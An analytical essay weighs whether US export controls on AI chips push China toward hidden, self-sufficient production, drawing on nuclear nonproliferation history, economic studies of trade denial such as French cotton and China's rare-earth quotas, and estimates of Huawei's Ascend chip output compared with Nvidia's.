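The design of Iraq's Osirak reactor didn't suit a weapons programme, as The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War* explains. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, later judged that visual checks and accounting for the fuel would have exposed any misuse. France supplied the fuel and would probably have stopped deliveries if it had caught Iraq making plutonium.

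In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used new Iraqi sources to argue that the raid on the Osirak reactor set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. The new programme was grossly inefficient, yet ten years after the raid Iraq was on the threshold of being able to make nuclear weapons.

The slower route was uranium enrichment. Iraq put most of its effort into electromagnetic separation, a method the United States had used in the Second World War and then dropped as wasteful, so few people abroad expected anyone to try it. In 1987 Iraq also started work on gas centrifuges, cylinders that spin uranium gas so fast that the heavier isotope collects near the wall. According to exportcontrols.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks*, Iraq began with an inefficient, decades-old American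 design that had never been classified. Iraqi engineers had trouble making the parts, and the German firm H+H became one of their most important contacts. The hidden programme was therefore never fully independent of foreign suppliers.

Outsiders still missed most of Iraq's nuclear programme. IAEA inspectors regularly visited the main nuclear site at Tuwaitha, while Iraqi scientists did secret work in other buildings there. When the Gulf War began in January 1991, American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list. After Iraq's defeat, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they found more than twenty. In June 1991 they photographed lorries driving off with electromagnetic separators while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. If Iraq had not lost the war, the programme might have stayed hidden for years longer.

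Even so, Iraq had not enriched enough uranium for a single bomb. After invading Kuwait in 1990, it began a crash plan to make one with foreign-made fuel from its inspected research reactors instead, which suggests that the secret plants were slow.

Much of the argument over Braut-Hegghammer's account is about what Iraq would have done without the raid. Hal Brands and David Palkki, two American scholars who read captured Iraqi records, argued in 2011 that Saddam Hussein had wanted a bomb since the 1970s so that he could fight a long conventional war against Israel. If so, the raid changed Iraq's methods and urgency more than its goal. The programme could still have been drifting before 1981, because a ruler can want a bomb for years without organising anyone to build it. Defenders of the raid also say it delayed an Iraqi bomb, and Braut-Hegghammer's finding about the slower route partly supports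 them.

After an air raid, a government has an obvious reason to hide what it builds next, because its enemies may destroy whatever they can see. An export control gives it a reason to make the refused item at home, but not to conceal the result unless publicity might bring further penalties, as China's supercomputing centres had reason to fear.

The parallel with AI chips is the loss of a supplier who could see part of the programme. Iraq's Osirak reactor came with French technicians, French fuel and IAEA inspections, and the plants that replaced it had none of these. A Chinese company that switches from Nvidia to Huawei also leaves a supplier whose records foreign officials can demand, though Nvidia never had anything like an inspector's access.

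### The Additional Protocol

Throughout the 1980s, Iraq accepted regular inspections under the standard IAEA agreement for NPT members, in which inspectors check the nuclear material that a government declares. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), no state has tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under such an agreement. But inspectors working under these agreements missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria.

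The negotiators who drafted the standard agreement knew it wasn't designed to find secret plants. Baker reports two explanations from experts: the negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find such plants, and they thought a self-contained nuclear industry would be too difficult for most states to build. An AI agreement drafted today on the assumption that China can't make its own advanced chips could have the same gap.

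In 1997 the IAEA approved the Model Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplementary agreement. A state that adopts it must also tell the agency about its uranium mines, the other buildings on its nuclear sites, its workshops for centrifuges and similar equipment, and nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice. They can also ask to take environmental samples anywhere in the country, which is useful because handling uranium leaves microscopic particles behind. If the state can't give access to a location, it must make every reasonable effort to help in another way, such as by giving access to a neighbouring site.

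No state is publicly known to have built a secret reactor or enrichment plant while the IAEA's Additional Protocol applied to it. Baker nevertheless calls the protocol nearly untested, because Iran is the only state that appears to have pursued weapons while subject to it. Inspectors found particles of processed uranium at three suspect Iranian sites, but other governments had tipped them off about at least some of these, and Baker considers such tips irreplaceable. The IAEA is also slow to reach conclusions. For 2021, it had still not finished checking 60 of the 132 states with the protocol for undeclared nuclear activities.

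Finding a violation doesn't always end it. The first inspections of North Korea showed that it had processed more plutonium than it had admitted, yet it later left the NPT and built weapons. *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* counts the inspections as a success because their evidence made an international response possible.

Iraq's secrecy eventually led to better oversight, but only after a war exposed the programme. Governments also already had a treaty and an inspectorate to build on, neither of which exists for AI.

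### Kemp's case against supply controls

Inspectors and intelligence agencies often find secret programmes by tracking what they buy. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argues that this is no longer enough for uranium enrichment, because nearly all states could now build the basic 1960s gas centrifuge without foreign help or controlled materials.

Kemp studied 21 centrifuge programmes and spoke to technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, writes in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that thirteen of the twenty states that built enrichment facilities did so without outside help. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) instead counts 14 countries that acquired centrifuges with minimal staff and equipment.

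Centrifuge programmes could be small. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes Kemp's comparison with the wartime American plant at Oak Ridge, which employed some 12,000 people and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that enriched enough uranium for one bomb a year. Such a plant would fit in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator, and in 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million. Australia started its centrifuge project in the 1960s with two engineers and never had more than six researchers on it in the first three years.

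Countries seem to have taken about a year or two on average to develop a basic centrifuge, though the times varied too much to predict how long another country would need. Building a plant takes longer. Iran started its centrifuge work in the mid-1980s and did not announce its first enriched uranium from a working set of machines until 2006, even though it had Pakistani designs.

Kemp's evidence is stronger on what states can do than on what weapon-seekers actually did. Many of the countries that mastered the centrifuge, such as Italy and Sweden, never built a bomb, and several of those that wanted one took foreign help. Wood and colleagues trace centrifuge technology from the Netherlands to Pakistan and on to Libya, Iran and North Korea. An early American study by Union Carbide, a contractor to the Atomic Energy Commission, had predicted this, finding that even a fairly undeveloped country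 could secretly build a small centrifuge plant but would need help to do it quickly (National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*). If so, refusing help delays a programme.

Kemp accepts much of this but thinks controls still make the work harder, hold back high-performance centrifuges and obstruct other routes to a bomb. They can also add to the problems of a government that can't run a research programme, as in Libya and possibly Iraq.

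Libya's dependence on imports also exposed it. Western intelligence services had penetrated the Pakistani network that supplied it, and in October 2003 they had a ship carrying centrifuge parts diverted before it reached Libya. Two months later Libya gave up its programme. A state that makes its own centrifuges leaves far fewer orders to trace, and this part of the nuclear record best supports critics of the chip controls. But a programme with a foreign supplier can still stay hidden. Syria built its secret reactor with help from North Korea, which also had no interest in revealing it.

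China also completed its bomb after losing foreign help. In 1959 the Soviet Union refused to hand over a sample weapon, and in 1960 it recalled its advisers. China tested a bomb in October 1964, using uranium from a plant it had begun with Soviet help. American satellites had photographed the test site, and the US Secretary of State announced weeks in advance that a test might be near. But American analysts, who could see the enrichment plant's buildings, misjudged what it was producing and expected a plutonium bomb. The programme had been secret from the start, so the Soviet withdrawal can't explain its secrecy.

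### Miller's case for sanctions

Nicholas Miller (2014) judged American pressure more favourably in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, though the study covered economic and political sanctions and not only controls on technology. It analysed a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000 and a list of American sanctions against nuclear programmes. In the late 1970s Congress made the threat of such sanctions credible by writing it into law. After that, governments that depended on the United States for trade or protection had much to lose by starting a nuclear programme, and most didn't start one. The regimes that did were isolated and had less to lose, so sanctions against them usually failed.

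The visible record therefore makes sanctions look less effective than they are. Sanctions stopped only 3 of the 22 programmes in Miller's later book once they had started (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019, *Roundtable XI-9*). But nearly a dozen countries began programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple did in the decades that followed (Brown University, *Nicholas Miller*).

In the same period, the NPT took effect in 1970 and the main nuclear exporters began to coordinate their controls later that decade. Julia Macdonald, one of the reviewers in the roundtable, points out that these changes make it difficult to isolate the effect of American policy. Some of the decline that Miller attributes to sanctions may be due to export controls.

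South Korea and Taiwan show how denial of technology worked together with dependence on the United States. South Korea arranged to buy a French plant for separating plutonium, but the deal collapsed in 1976 under American pressure. Taiwan gave in to similar pressure in the 1970s, then secretly resumed some of the work. It stopped for good in 1988, after a senior Taiwanese scientist who had been informing the CIA left for the United States. Taiwan still relied on American protection, so Washington could end the programme once it found out. Bell (2023) adds West Germany and Sweden to the allies that Washington coerced or persuaded to give up nuclear programmes.

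This supports the chip controls only indirectly. A state can avoid the sanctions Miller describes by not seeking a bomb, and Miller argues in CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019) that the threat of sanctions works only if governments believe restraint will be rewarded. The American chip rules include no limit on AI development that China could accept in return for full access to chips, so they can slow China down but give it no particular reason to show restraint.

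The Iranian case fits the claim that economic pressure reduces oversight more closely. Under a 2015 agreement that lifted sanctions, Iran applied the Additional Protocol and let inspectors monitor its production of centrifuges. The United States withdrew in 2018 and reimposed sanctions, despite evidence that Iran was complying. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the protocol, and inspectors lost track of how many centrifuges it was making. But Iran did this to retaliate, not because it had just found substitutes for foreign technology. China has no comparable inspections of its AI industry to end, but it could refuse to negotiate any.

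### How AI chips differ from uranium

The critics' comparison between nuclear technology and AI chips is weakest on manufacturing and strongest on inspection.

| | Uranium enrichment | Advanced AI chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suppliers | States can build basic centrifuges without controlled imports | One company sells the most advanced lithography machines, and three make most of the HBM |
| Size of plant | A school cafeteria for one bomb a year | A leading chip factory costs more than $20 billion |
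| Counting | Inspectors weigh and measure material; 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched form counts as roughly one weapon's worth | Chips are separate objects that can carry serial numbers, but there are millions of them |
| Speed of change | A 1960s design is still good enough | Makers release new generations every year or two |
| Civilian demand | Mainly fuel for power stations | Most large industries |
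| Duty to declare | Binding on NPT members without nuclear weapons | None |

Kemp found that supply controls no longer stop states from enriching uranium. This is poor evidence that controls would also fail to stop a state from making advanced chips, because a modern chip factory, unlike a centrifuge workshop, can't easily operate without the few companies that sell the best equipment.

AI development is also harder to fit into a small building. At 700 watts each, the 13,000 H100s that could in theory perform 10²⁶ operations in three months would draw

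13,000 × 700 watts ≈ 9 megawatts,

before cooling and networking, and the largest training runs now need far more. That is too much for Kemp's single diesel generator, and outsiders can look for a power supply of that size. On the other hand, computing leaves nothing like the uranium particles that gave away the Iranian sites. Once someone has removed the chips, a sample from the floor won't show what they computed.

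Civilian demand makes chips harder to control than centrifuges. Iraq's secret plants had one customer, the Iraqi state, which paid for every failed attempt. Huawei can sell imperfect chips to Chinese internet companies and use the income to improve them. Export controls have given it more of those customers. A Chinese chip industry could therefore keep growing without a government crash programme, and it would have commercial reasons to advertise its products.

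Whether rapid progress in AI helps or undermines the controls may depend on their aim. According to Nextgov, Kemp argues that the technology for making nuclear weapons stood still while more and more states became able to master it. In AI, a country with five-year-old chips falls further behind the leaders each year, so the controls could keep working if the aim is to preserve a lead. But if the worry is about a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, every improvement in Chinese chips or training methods brings that level closer. The controls would then only delay it, as export controls did with the centrifuge.

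The biggest difference may be legal. Baker notes that states generally have no peaceful reason to hide a nuclear facility, so finding one that a government should have declared is strong evidence of a violation. Companies keep data centres secret for ordinary business reasons, and no treaty obliges China to report them, so American intelligence could find every large data centre in China without finding a violation.

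Baker is nevertheless fairly optimistic about verifying an AI treaty. Baker argues that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems would be no worse than those governments overcame in nuclear arms control. That preparation includes developing mechanisms built into chips that can check what the chips are doing without exposing their owners' secrets. If China's AI ran on Chinese chips, Chinese designers would have to supply these mechanisms, and foreign inspectors would need a way to confirm that they were genuine.

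Inspectors would also find AI models harder to account for than uranium. Each bomb needs its own enriched material, and nuclear inspectors can learn a good deal from how much is missing. A trained AI model is a file that its owner can copy to another data centre in a few hours without anything going missing.

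## Economic theory and statistical studies of firms under trade denial

Case histories cannot show what a country would have done if sales had continued. Economists try to estimate this by comparing firms, regions or industries. Much of their research concerns cotton, rare earths or industrial chemicals, and the studies of Chinese firms mostly cover the years before October 2022. This research is still the best evidence on the first two steps of the backfire argument, which are that denial causes substitution and that this substitution comes sooner than it otherwise would have.

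### Two opposed effects

When a supplier stops selling, its customers pay more for worse substitutes. They also lose the know-how they gained through technical support and joint research with the supplier. Both effects make them less productive and leave them less money for their own research.

Two other effects favour substitution. One is infant-industry protection. A new producer usually makes worse goods at a higher cost than an established foreign rival, but improves with practice. If something keeps the foreign goods out for long enough, the newcomer may learn to compete without protection. Governments usually provide this protection with a tariff, but a foreign export ban also provides it.

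The other is induced innovation, where a change in the price or supply of an input changes what inventors work on. Their response depends on how easily users can replace the scarce input. If something else can do the same job, inventors improve the substitute, because many more people now use it. If nothing else can, they look for ways to use less of the scarce input. A Chinese AI company that can't buy enough Nvidia chips could write better software for Huawei's chips, which would help make Chinese AI independent of foreign suppliers. Or it could find training methods that need fewer operations, which would work just as well on smuggled Nvidia chips.

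Trade denial generally hurts firms that use the denied product and helps local firms that make a rival one. American controls cover both AI chips and the machines for making them, so a Chinese foundry such as SMIC is affected both ways. It gains customers who can no longer buy foreign chips but loses access to the best equipment for making their chips, and we can't tell from theory alone which effect is larger.

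### Difference-in-differences

Most of the studies below use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose that the US government puts some Chinese firms on a restricted list, and a researcher counts the patents that the average firm files each year:

| | Before the listing | After the listing | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Listed firms | 50 | 54 | +4 |
| Similar unlisted firms | 40 | 50 | +10 |

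The estimated effect of the listing is the difference between the two changes:

4 − 10 = −6 patents a year.

The listed firms' patents rose to 54, but they would have reached 60 if they had grown as much as the other firms' patents. Someone who looked only at the listed firms would miss this shortfall and might conclude that the listing did no harm, or even helped.

The estimate is right only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the listing. Nobody can observe that, so researchers check whether the two groups moved in parallel in earlier years.

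A more serious limitation is that the method can't detect anything that affects both groups equally. Suppose the Chinese government responds to the listings by subsidising the whole industry, which adds five patents a year to every firm. Without the subsidies, the changes would have been −1 and +5, and the estimate would still be −6. The backfire argument is largely about this kind of national response, so a negative estimate for listed firms doesn't refute it. The October 2022 chip rules are even harder to study this way because they apply to all of China, leaving no unaffected Chinese firms for comparison.

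### Cotton in France and Britain

During the Napoleonic Wars of 1803–15, France tried to keep British goods out of continental Europe. British cotton spinning was far more advanced than French. In 1790 Britain had about 18,000 spinning jennies, an early spinning machine, and France had about 900. Traders got around the blockade by using longer routes, which made British yarn much more expensive to bring to northern France but changed the cost little in the south.

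Juhász (2018), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, used this accident of geography to test the infant-industry argument. Mechanised spinning expanded more in regions where the cost of trading with Britain rose more. In an earlier draft, Juhász (2015) compared regions at the 25th and 75th percentiles of cost increases. The predicted difference in their spinning capacity was about as large as the average region's entire capacity at the end of the blockade. Each additional spindle that a region had in 1812 because of the blockade led to about three additional spindles in 1840. The better-protected regions had higher industrial output per person into the second half of the nineteenth century, but not after that.

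This is good evidence that an interruption in trade can create an industry that survives after trade resumes. The case also resembles the chip controls in one important way, because until 1843 Britain banned the export of spinning machines and the emigration of skilled workers. But the French got blueprints and help from some English and Irish engineers, and a spinning jenny cost only about seven weeks of a spinner's wages. A Chinese chipmaker can't replace an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine so cheaply. France also kept tariffs on British cotton goods after the wars, so its spinners may not have been able to compete under free trade, although French cotton exports did grow.

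Juhász told the American Economic Association (2017) that infant-industry arguments work only for countries behind the technological frontier. China is behind in advanced chips, so the argument could apply there. Juhász also warned against applying the result to the present, because companies now move technology and people between countries much more easily, so latecomers may catch up without protection. The chip controls restrict this movement, which makes the warning less relevant to China than to most countries.

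The American Civil War caused a shortage of an input rather than of a competing product. In 1860 Britain got 77% of its raw cotton from the American South and 17% from India. After the Union Navy blockaded the Southern ports, British cotton textile output fell by as much as half, and hundreds of thousands of mill workers lost their jobs or had their hours cut. The mills turned to Indian cotton, which was lower in quality and hard to clean.

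*Necessity is the Mother of Invention* (Hanlon, 2014) compared patents for the machines that cleaned and prepared cotton with patents for other spinning technology. Inventors patented simple improvements to the preparatory machines within the first year of the American Civil War. These patents peaked three years into the war and stayed high for one or two years after it ended. By a rough calculation, mills wasted 19 to 30% less Indian cotton in 1868 than in 1862. The British government hardly intervened, so scarcity alone was enough to redirect research.

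British mills recovered with the help of a large, inventive machinery industry that already existed nearby. Chinese chipmakers have a weaker one, which their government is trying to build up at the same time. But the size of the market for a substitute also matters, and this favours China, whose internet companies would buy many AI chips. Hanlon found that inventors paid little attention to cotton from Brazil and Egypt because those countries supplied too little to justify the effort.

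### China's rare-earth limits of 2010

China itself has tried denying an essential input to other countries. Rare earths are 17 metals used in products such as magnets, catalysts and batteries, and in 2009 China mined almost all of the world's supply. In July 2010 it cut its export quota for the second half of the year by 72%. Prices rose to between 10 and 45 times their earlier level, depending on the metal. China ended the quotas in 2015 after losing a case at the World Trade Organization.

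In *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (2025), Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues estimated how exposed each manufacturing industry was, based on which rare earths it used, how much of them it used and how hard each one was to replace. They then counted patents for using rare earths more efficiently or doing without them. Outside China, industries one standard deviation more exposed than average obtained 7.4% more of these patents after 2010, and their exports grew 0.35 percentage points a year faster. Exposed industries in China showed no clear increase in either patents or export growth.

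Critics of the chip controls can reasonably cite China's restrictions as a case of denial that strengthened the industries it should have weakened. In Alfaro and colleagues' model, new technology offsets almost all of the damage to other countries. But when technology can't adjust, as in the short run, the restrictions hurt those countries badly and benefit China.

The rare-earth case is weaker evidence for an independent supply chain. Manufacturers learned to use less of the metals, but efforts to mine and process them outside China progressed slowly. Mountain Pass, the main American mine, reopened, soon closed because of a bankruptcy, and restarted only in 2018. If chips follow the same pattern, the controls will improve Chinese training methods sooner than Chinese chip production. The surge in patents also faded after 2015, when the metals were easy to buy again.

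### Japan's controls on chip chemicals

Japan's dispute with South Korea in 2019 is the closest of these cases to the chip controls. That July, Japan tightened its rules on exporting three chemicals that chipmakers need. Exporters had to apply for a licence for each transaction and could no longer be sure of getting one, although Japan didn't ban the sales (Korea Economic Institute, *Disrupting Supply Chains*).

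Makioka and Zhang (2024) found in *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* that the effect differed greatly between the chemicals. Japanese exports to South Korea of hydrogen fluoride, which removes unwanted material from chips, fell by an estimated 96.8% in the first three months and had not recovered by 2021. Total exports of photoresist, a light-sensitive coating used in lithography, hardly changed, because the rules covered less than 1% of that trade by weight.

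South Korea replaced the Japanese supplies mainly by importing from elsewhere. It bought more hydrogen fluoride from Taiwan and the United States, and its photoresist imports from Belgium rose about tenfold. According to news reports, Samsung was buying photoresist from a Belgian joint venture partly owned by JSR, a Japanese company. Makioka and Zhang found that domestic production also grew, both at Korean firms and at the Korean subsidiaries of Japanese firms.

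Companies that lose a supplier seem to look for another foreign one before they try the harder task of making the product at home. The United States has tried to stop Chinese firms from doing this by applying its rules to goods made abroad and persuading the Netherlands to restrict exports of lithography machines. Chinese firms therefore have more reason to develop domestic replacements than South Korean firms had.

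### What happened to listed Chinese firms

Several studies directly examine Chinese firms that the US government put on the Entity List and similar lists. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, uses a database of business relationships to follow listed Chinese firms and their American suppliers until 2023.

The listed firms lost American suppliers and found new Chinese ones, so their total number of suppliers hardly changed. Their existing suppliers in other countries also earned more after the listings, especially those in countries allied with the United States. These findings support the claim that denial causes substitution, though some of the substitutes were foreign. They don't show how good the substitutes were, because a database of supplier relationships doesn't measure quality.

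The study is better known for its estimate of the cost to American companies. The average affected supplier's share price fell by 2.5%, a total loss of about $130 billion in market value. The suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% and their employment by 6.6%, and in the following three years they didn't replace the lost customers with new ones at home or in allied countries.

More important for oversight, American suppliers also withdrew from Chinese customers that were not on any list. They ended 50 to 75% more of these relationships than similar suppliers did, and started 60 to 68% fewer new ones with Chinese firms. Crosignani and colleagues suggest that the suppliers feared future controls, or feared that their customers would resell goods to listed firms. A supplier has no new sales records for a customer it has dropped, so the American government probably lost sight of more Chinese buyers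 than it would have if suppliers had done only what the rules required.

In the World Bank study *Technological Decoupling?*, Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2025) compared 182 listed firms with unlisted Chinese firms that had similar patent histories, to see whether the listed firms became more inventive. After listing, they applied for 9.9% fewer patents than expected from the comparison group, or 14.0% fewer when patents are weighted by citations. The firms were listed between 2013 and 2019, before the controls on AI chips.

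Firms that had worked with American inventors suffered most of the loss. Listed firms without such ties applied for more patents overall, mainly because more of them started patenting. Firms in the top tenth of their industry lost less than others. That matters because a country can build advanced chips with a few excellent companies even if most fall behind.

Patenting by unlisted Chinese firms fell slightly in the listed firms' technology fields and in downstream fields, which use the listed firms' technology. It rose modestly in upstream fields, which produce technology that the listed firms use. Han, Jiang and Mei similarly found that sanctioned Chinese firms and the businesses downstream of them became less profitable and less innovative, while upstream firms became more productive and did more original research.

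The businesses upstream of a chip designer such as Huawei include the makers of chip machinery and materials that China needs for an independent supply chain. American pressure can therefore weaken a listed company while strengthening its suppliers. But the increase was small and came before the United States tightened its controls on chipmaking equipment and memory. Upstream firms now face more restrictions themselves.

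### Whether China still depends on American knowledge

Other studies use patents to measure the flow of ideas between the United States and China. In *Sino-US S&T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted cross-border patent applications in about 39,000 narrow fields from 2015 to 2020. They found that US-China tensions had no significant effect overall, but that applications fell sharply in a few fields. These tended to be fields that draw heavily on basic science and where China had nearly caught up with the United States.

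The result fits American claims to restrict only a few sensitive technologies, but the data end almost two years before the October 2022 rules. In addition, American companies apply for patents in China partly to protect their sales there, so a fall in applications may mean that they expect to sell less, even if Chinese engineers can still read about the inventions.

Chen and Esposito (2026), in *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation*, searched millions of Chinese patents for scientific phrases and looked up which countries had produced earlier papers containing the same phrases. China's share rose from 1% in 2000 to 26% in 2025, while the American share fell from 32% to 17%. China overtook the United States in 2021. By 2025 it was also ahead in semiconductors and AI, but still slightly behind in high-performance computing.

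Much of the older science behind Chinese patents is still American in origin. Among phrases that were more than ten years old when they appeared in a patent, 41% came first from American papers and 3% from Chinese ones. Among newer phrases, 46% came first from Chinese papers and 12% from American ones.

This long trend supports defenders of the controls on timing, since China was becoming less dependent on American science well before October 2022. American pressure may still have sped up the trend, because the United States had been adding many Chinese firms to the Entity List since 2018. Chen and Esposito didn't try to separate the effect of that pressure from the existing trend. They argue that splitting Chinese from American science makes it more likely that dangerous technologies will develop without mutual oversight. This is close to the critics' worry about AI, but they cite earlier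 work for the claim and didn't test it.

Relying on Chinese science is also different from having a Chinese supply chain, because a Beijing laboratory can publish all the research behind a new chip while the factory that makes it uses Dutch machines.

### Where the results conflict

The French spinners and the foreign users of rare earths did better than similar regions or industries, while listed Chinese firms fell behind. This may be partly because the French advantage grew over decades, whereas Cao and colleagues could follow most listed firms for only a few years. Those firms may still recover once they have replaced what they lost, but the study found no early sign of this, and the decline in high-technology patents grew larger two years after a listing.

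What each group lost probably matters more. The French spinners lost a competitor, the listed Chinese firms lost suppliers and research partners, and the rare-earth users lost a supplier but kept their engineers, foreign partners and access to every other kind of equipment. The chip controls give Chinese chipmakers a protected market, as the blockade did for French spinners, but also take away the tools they need to supply it. None of the studies measures both effects together for advanced chips.

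The evidence that denial leads to substitution is strong, since almost every study that looked for substitution found some. The evidence that denial speeds up innovation is much weaker. Among Chinese firms, faster innovation appears mainly upstream, and the firms the United States targeted directly seem to have slowed down. A large national programme could still outweigh those losses, but comparisons between Chinese firms would not show this.

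### Why patents and revenue are weak evidence about chips

Patent counts give little idea of how many AI chips a country can make, because a chip factory also depends on thousands of small adjustments that engineers learn by practice and rarely publish. Two factories could use the same patented process and get very different numbers of working chips.

Revenue has a similar problem. Huawei also sells phones and network equipment, and a foundry can earn more by making large quantities of older chips for cars and appliances. In a protected market, high revenue may only mean that customers can't buy elsewhere. At the start of the Napoleonic blockade, French machine-spun yarn cost at least twice as much in Paris as British yarn in London, so a French spinning business could grow without being efficient.

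Averages are misleading too, because chip production is limited by its weakest stage. If Chinese firms improved at nine of ten stages but made no progress in lithography, a statistical study could report a large average gain while China still couldn't make the most advanced chips in quantity. Conversely, most listed firms could decline while one solved the problem that had held back the others.

Finally, patents may fall without a fall in invention. Patent offices publish what they receive, so a firm that fears further sanctions has a reason to keep its best work secret, as China's supercomputing centres did with their fastest machines. Cao and colleagues also caution that a listed firm expecting to sell less abroad has less need for foreign patents. Some of the 9.9% decline could therefore reflect secrecy or a change of business plans. If it reflects secrecy, the controls slowed Chinese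 innovation less than the estimate suggests and left outsiders able to see less of it.

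## Counts of AI chips made in China

Patents and revenue are poor guides to how many AI chips a country can make, so several groups of analysts have tried to count the chips. Huawei, which makes about half of China's own AI chips, doesn't publish full production figures. Analysts infer them from factory capacity, suppliers' accounts and dismantled chips. Their totals differ a lot, but those who compare Huawei with Nvidia find that Huawei produces only a few per cent as much AI computing power.

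### From wafers to finished chips

A foundry prints circuits on wafers, which are silicon discs 300 millimetres across, and cuts each wafer into rectangular dies. Some dies have defects and don't work. The share that does work is the yield. If defects fall at random with an average density D, a die of area A has a yield of about

yield = e^(−D × A),

so large dies fail much more often than small ones. The research group Epoch AI illustrates this with a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres. If 70% of those dies worked, the same density of defects would leave only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies working.

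AI chips need large dies. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, contains two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and its 2026 successor, the Ascend 950, contains two of about 400. At the defect density Epoch AI uses as an illustration, about 18% of the larger dies would work, compared with 35% of the smaller ones. More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, so each wafer would yield about 62 working small dies or 19 working large ones, ignoring waste at the edges. Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei shrank its dies, even though the 950 performs fewer operations per second than the 910C.

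The chip research firm SemiAnalysis put the capacity of the foundry SMIC for advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*). If SMIC gave 20,000 of those to the 910C, even the poor yield above would allow

20,000 wafers × 12 months × 19 dies ÷ 2 dies per chip ≈ 2.3 million chips a year.

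But each 910C also needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Patel and colleagues expected Changxin, China's main memory maker, to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 chips. In this example, the memory supply limits the estimate to 250,000 finished chips, and most of the dies would go unused. Assumptions about memory therefore affect the estimates in these studies more than any other assumption.

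### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI estimated Huawei's 2026 production by adding up every source of memory the company could use. The last column below gives its figures in H100-equivalents. An Ascend 950 performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, compared with the H100's 1,979 trillion, so it counts as roughly half an H100. Epoch AI's total implies that each 910C counts as about 0.8 of an H100.

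| Chip | Memory | Units | H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips in the same year, worth 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's share of Nvidia's output is therefore

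880,000 ÷ 23,000,000 ≈ 3.8%,

and it reaches only 6% at the upper end of Epoch AI's range. In practice Huawei is probably further behind, because its software makes less efficient use of the hardware.

About 43% of Huawei's computing power in this estimate depends on foreign HBM, most of it from a stockpile that Epoch AI expects to run out in 2026. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. It would grow from about 120,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 to about a million in 2028, but Nvidia's would approach 100 million.

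The 1% figure leaves out chips like the 950PR, which have no HBM. If their memory is Chinese, China's own memory supports about 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, or 2% of Nvidia's output. But these chips are less versatile. The 950PR is designed for the stage when a model reads a prompt, which involves a lot of arithmetic. Writing the answer requires constantly fetching data from memory, so the chip's slow memory holds the model back.

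The chips also contained foreign parts other than memory. Someone who took apart a 910C found dies from TSMC in Taiwan. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million such dies in breach of the controls, and they believe it also used shell companies to have TSMC make network switches and data-centre processors. Many of the chips counted in the "domestic" share of China's market were therefore only partly made in China.

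### Why the estimates differ

*China's AI Chip Deficit*, by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, starts from published projections of Huawei's output instead of modelling its parts. The median case assumes that Huawei makes a million chips in 2026, which gives it less than 3% of Nvidia's computing power that year and 1% in 2027. The aggressive case doubles Huawei's production, which puts the figure at 5% in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It falls each year because Nvidia's chips improve much faster.

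Patel and colleagues gave the widest range for 2026, from no more than 300,000 Ascend 910Cs if Huawei had only Chinese HBM to over 5 million if it had enough memory for every advanced die China could make. The higher figure is a ceiling that shows how much the memory controls matter, so it doesn't contradict Epoch AI's 1.5 million. The lower figure now looks too pessimistic. They thought the stockpile of foreign HBM would be gone by the end of 2025, and they dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models, but Huawei then designed a chip around it.

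The US Commerce Department forecast that China would make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, McGuire's median case assumed 400,000, and Patel and colleagues forecast 805,000. The market research firm IDC later counted about 812,000 Huawei chips shipped that year, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026). The government's number may have left out chips with Taiwanese dies, but anyone who relied on it would have greatly underestimated Huawei's sales. McGuire's aggressive case was about right for 2025, but even that case leaves Huawei far behind.

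These studies share sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be. For example, Epoch AI takes its figures for Changxin's HBM production from SemiAnalysis. If Changxin has more capacity than SemiAnalysis thinks, both estimates are too low.

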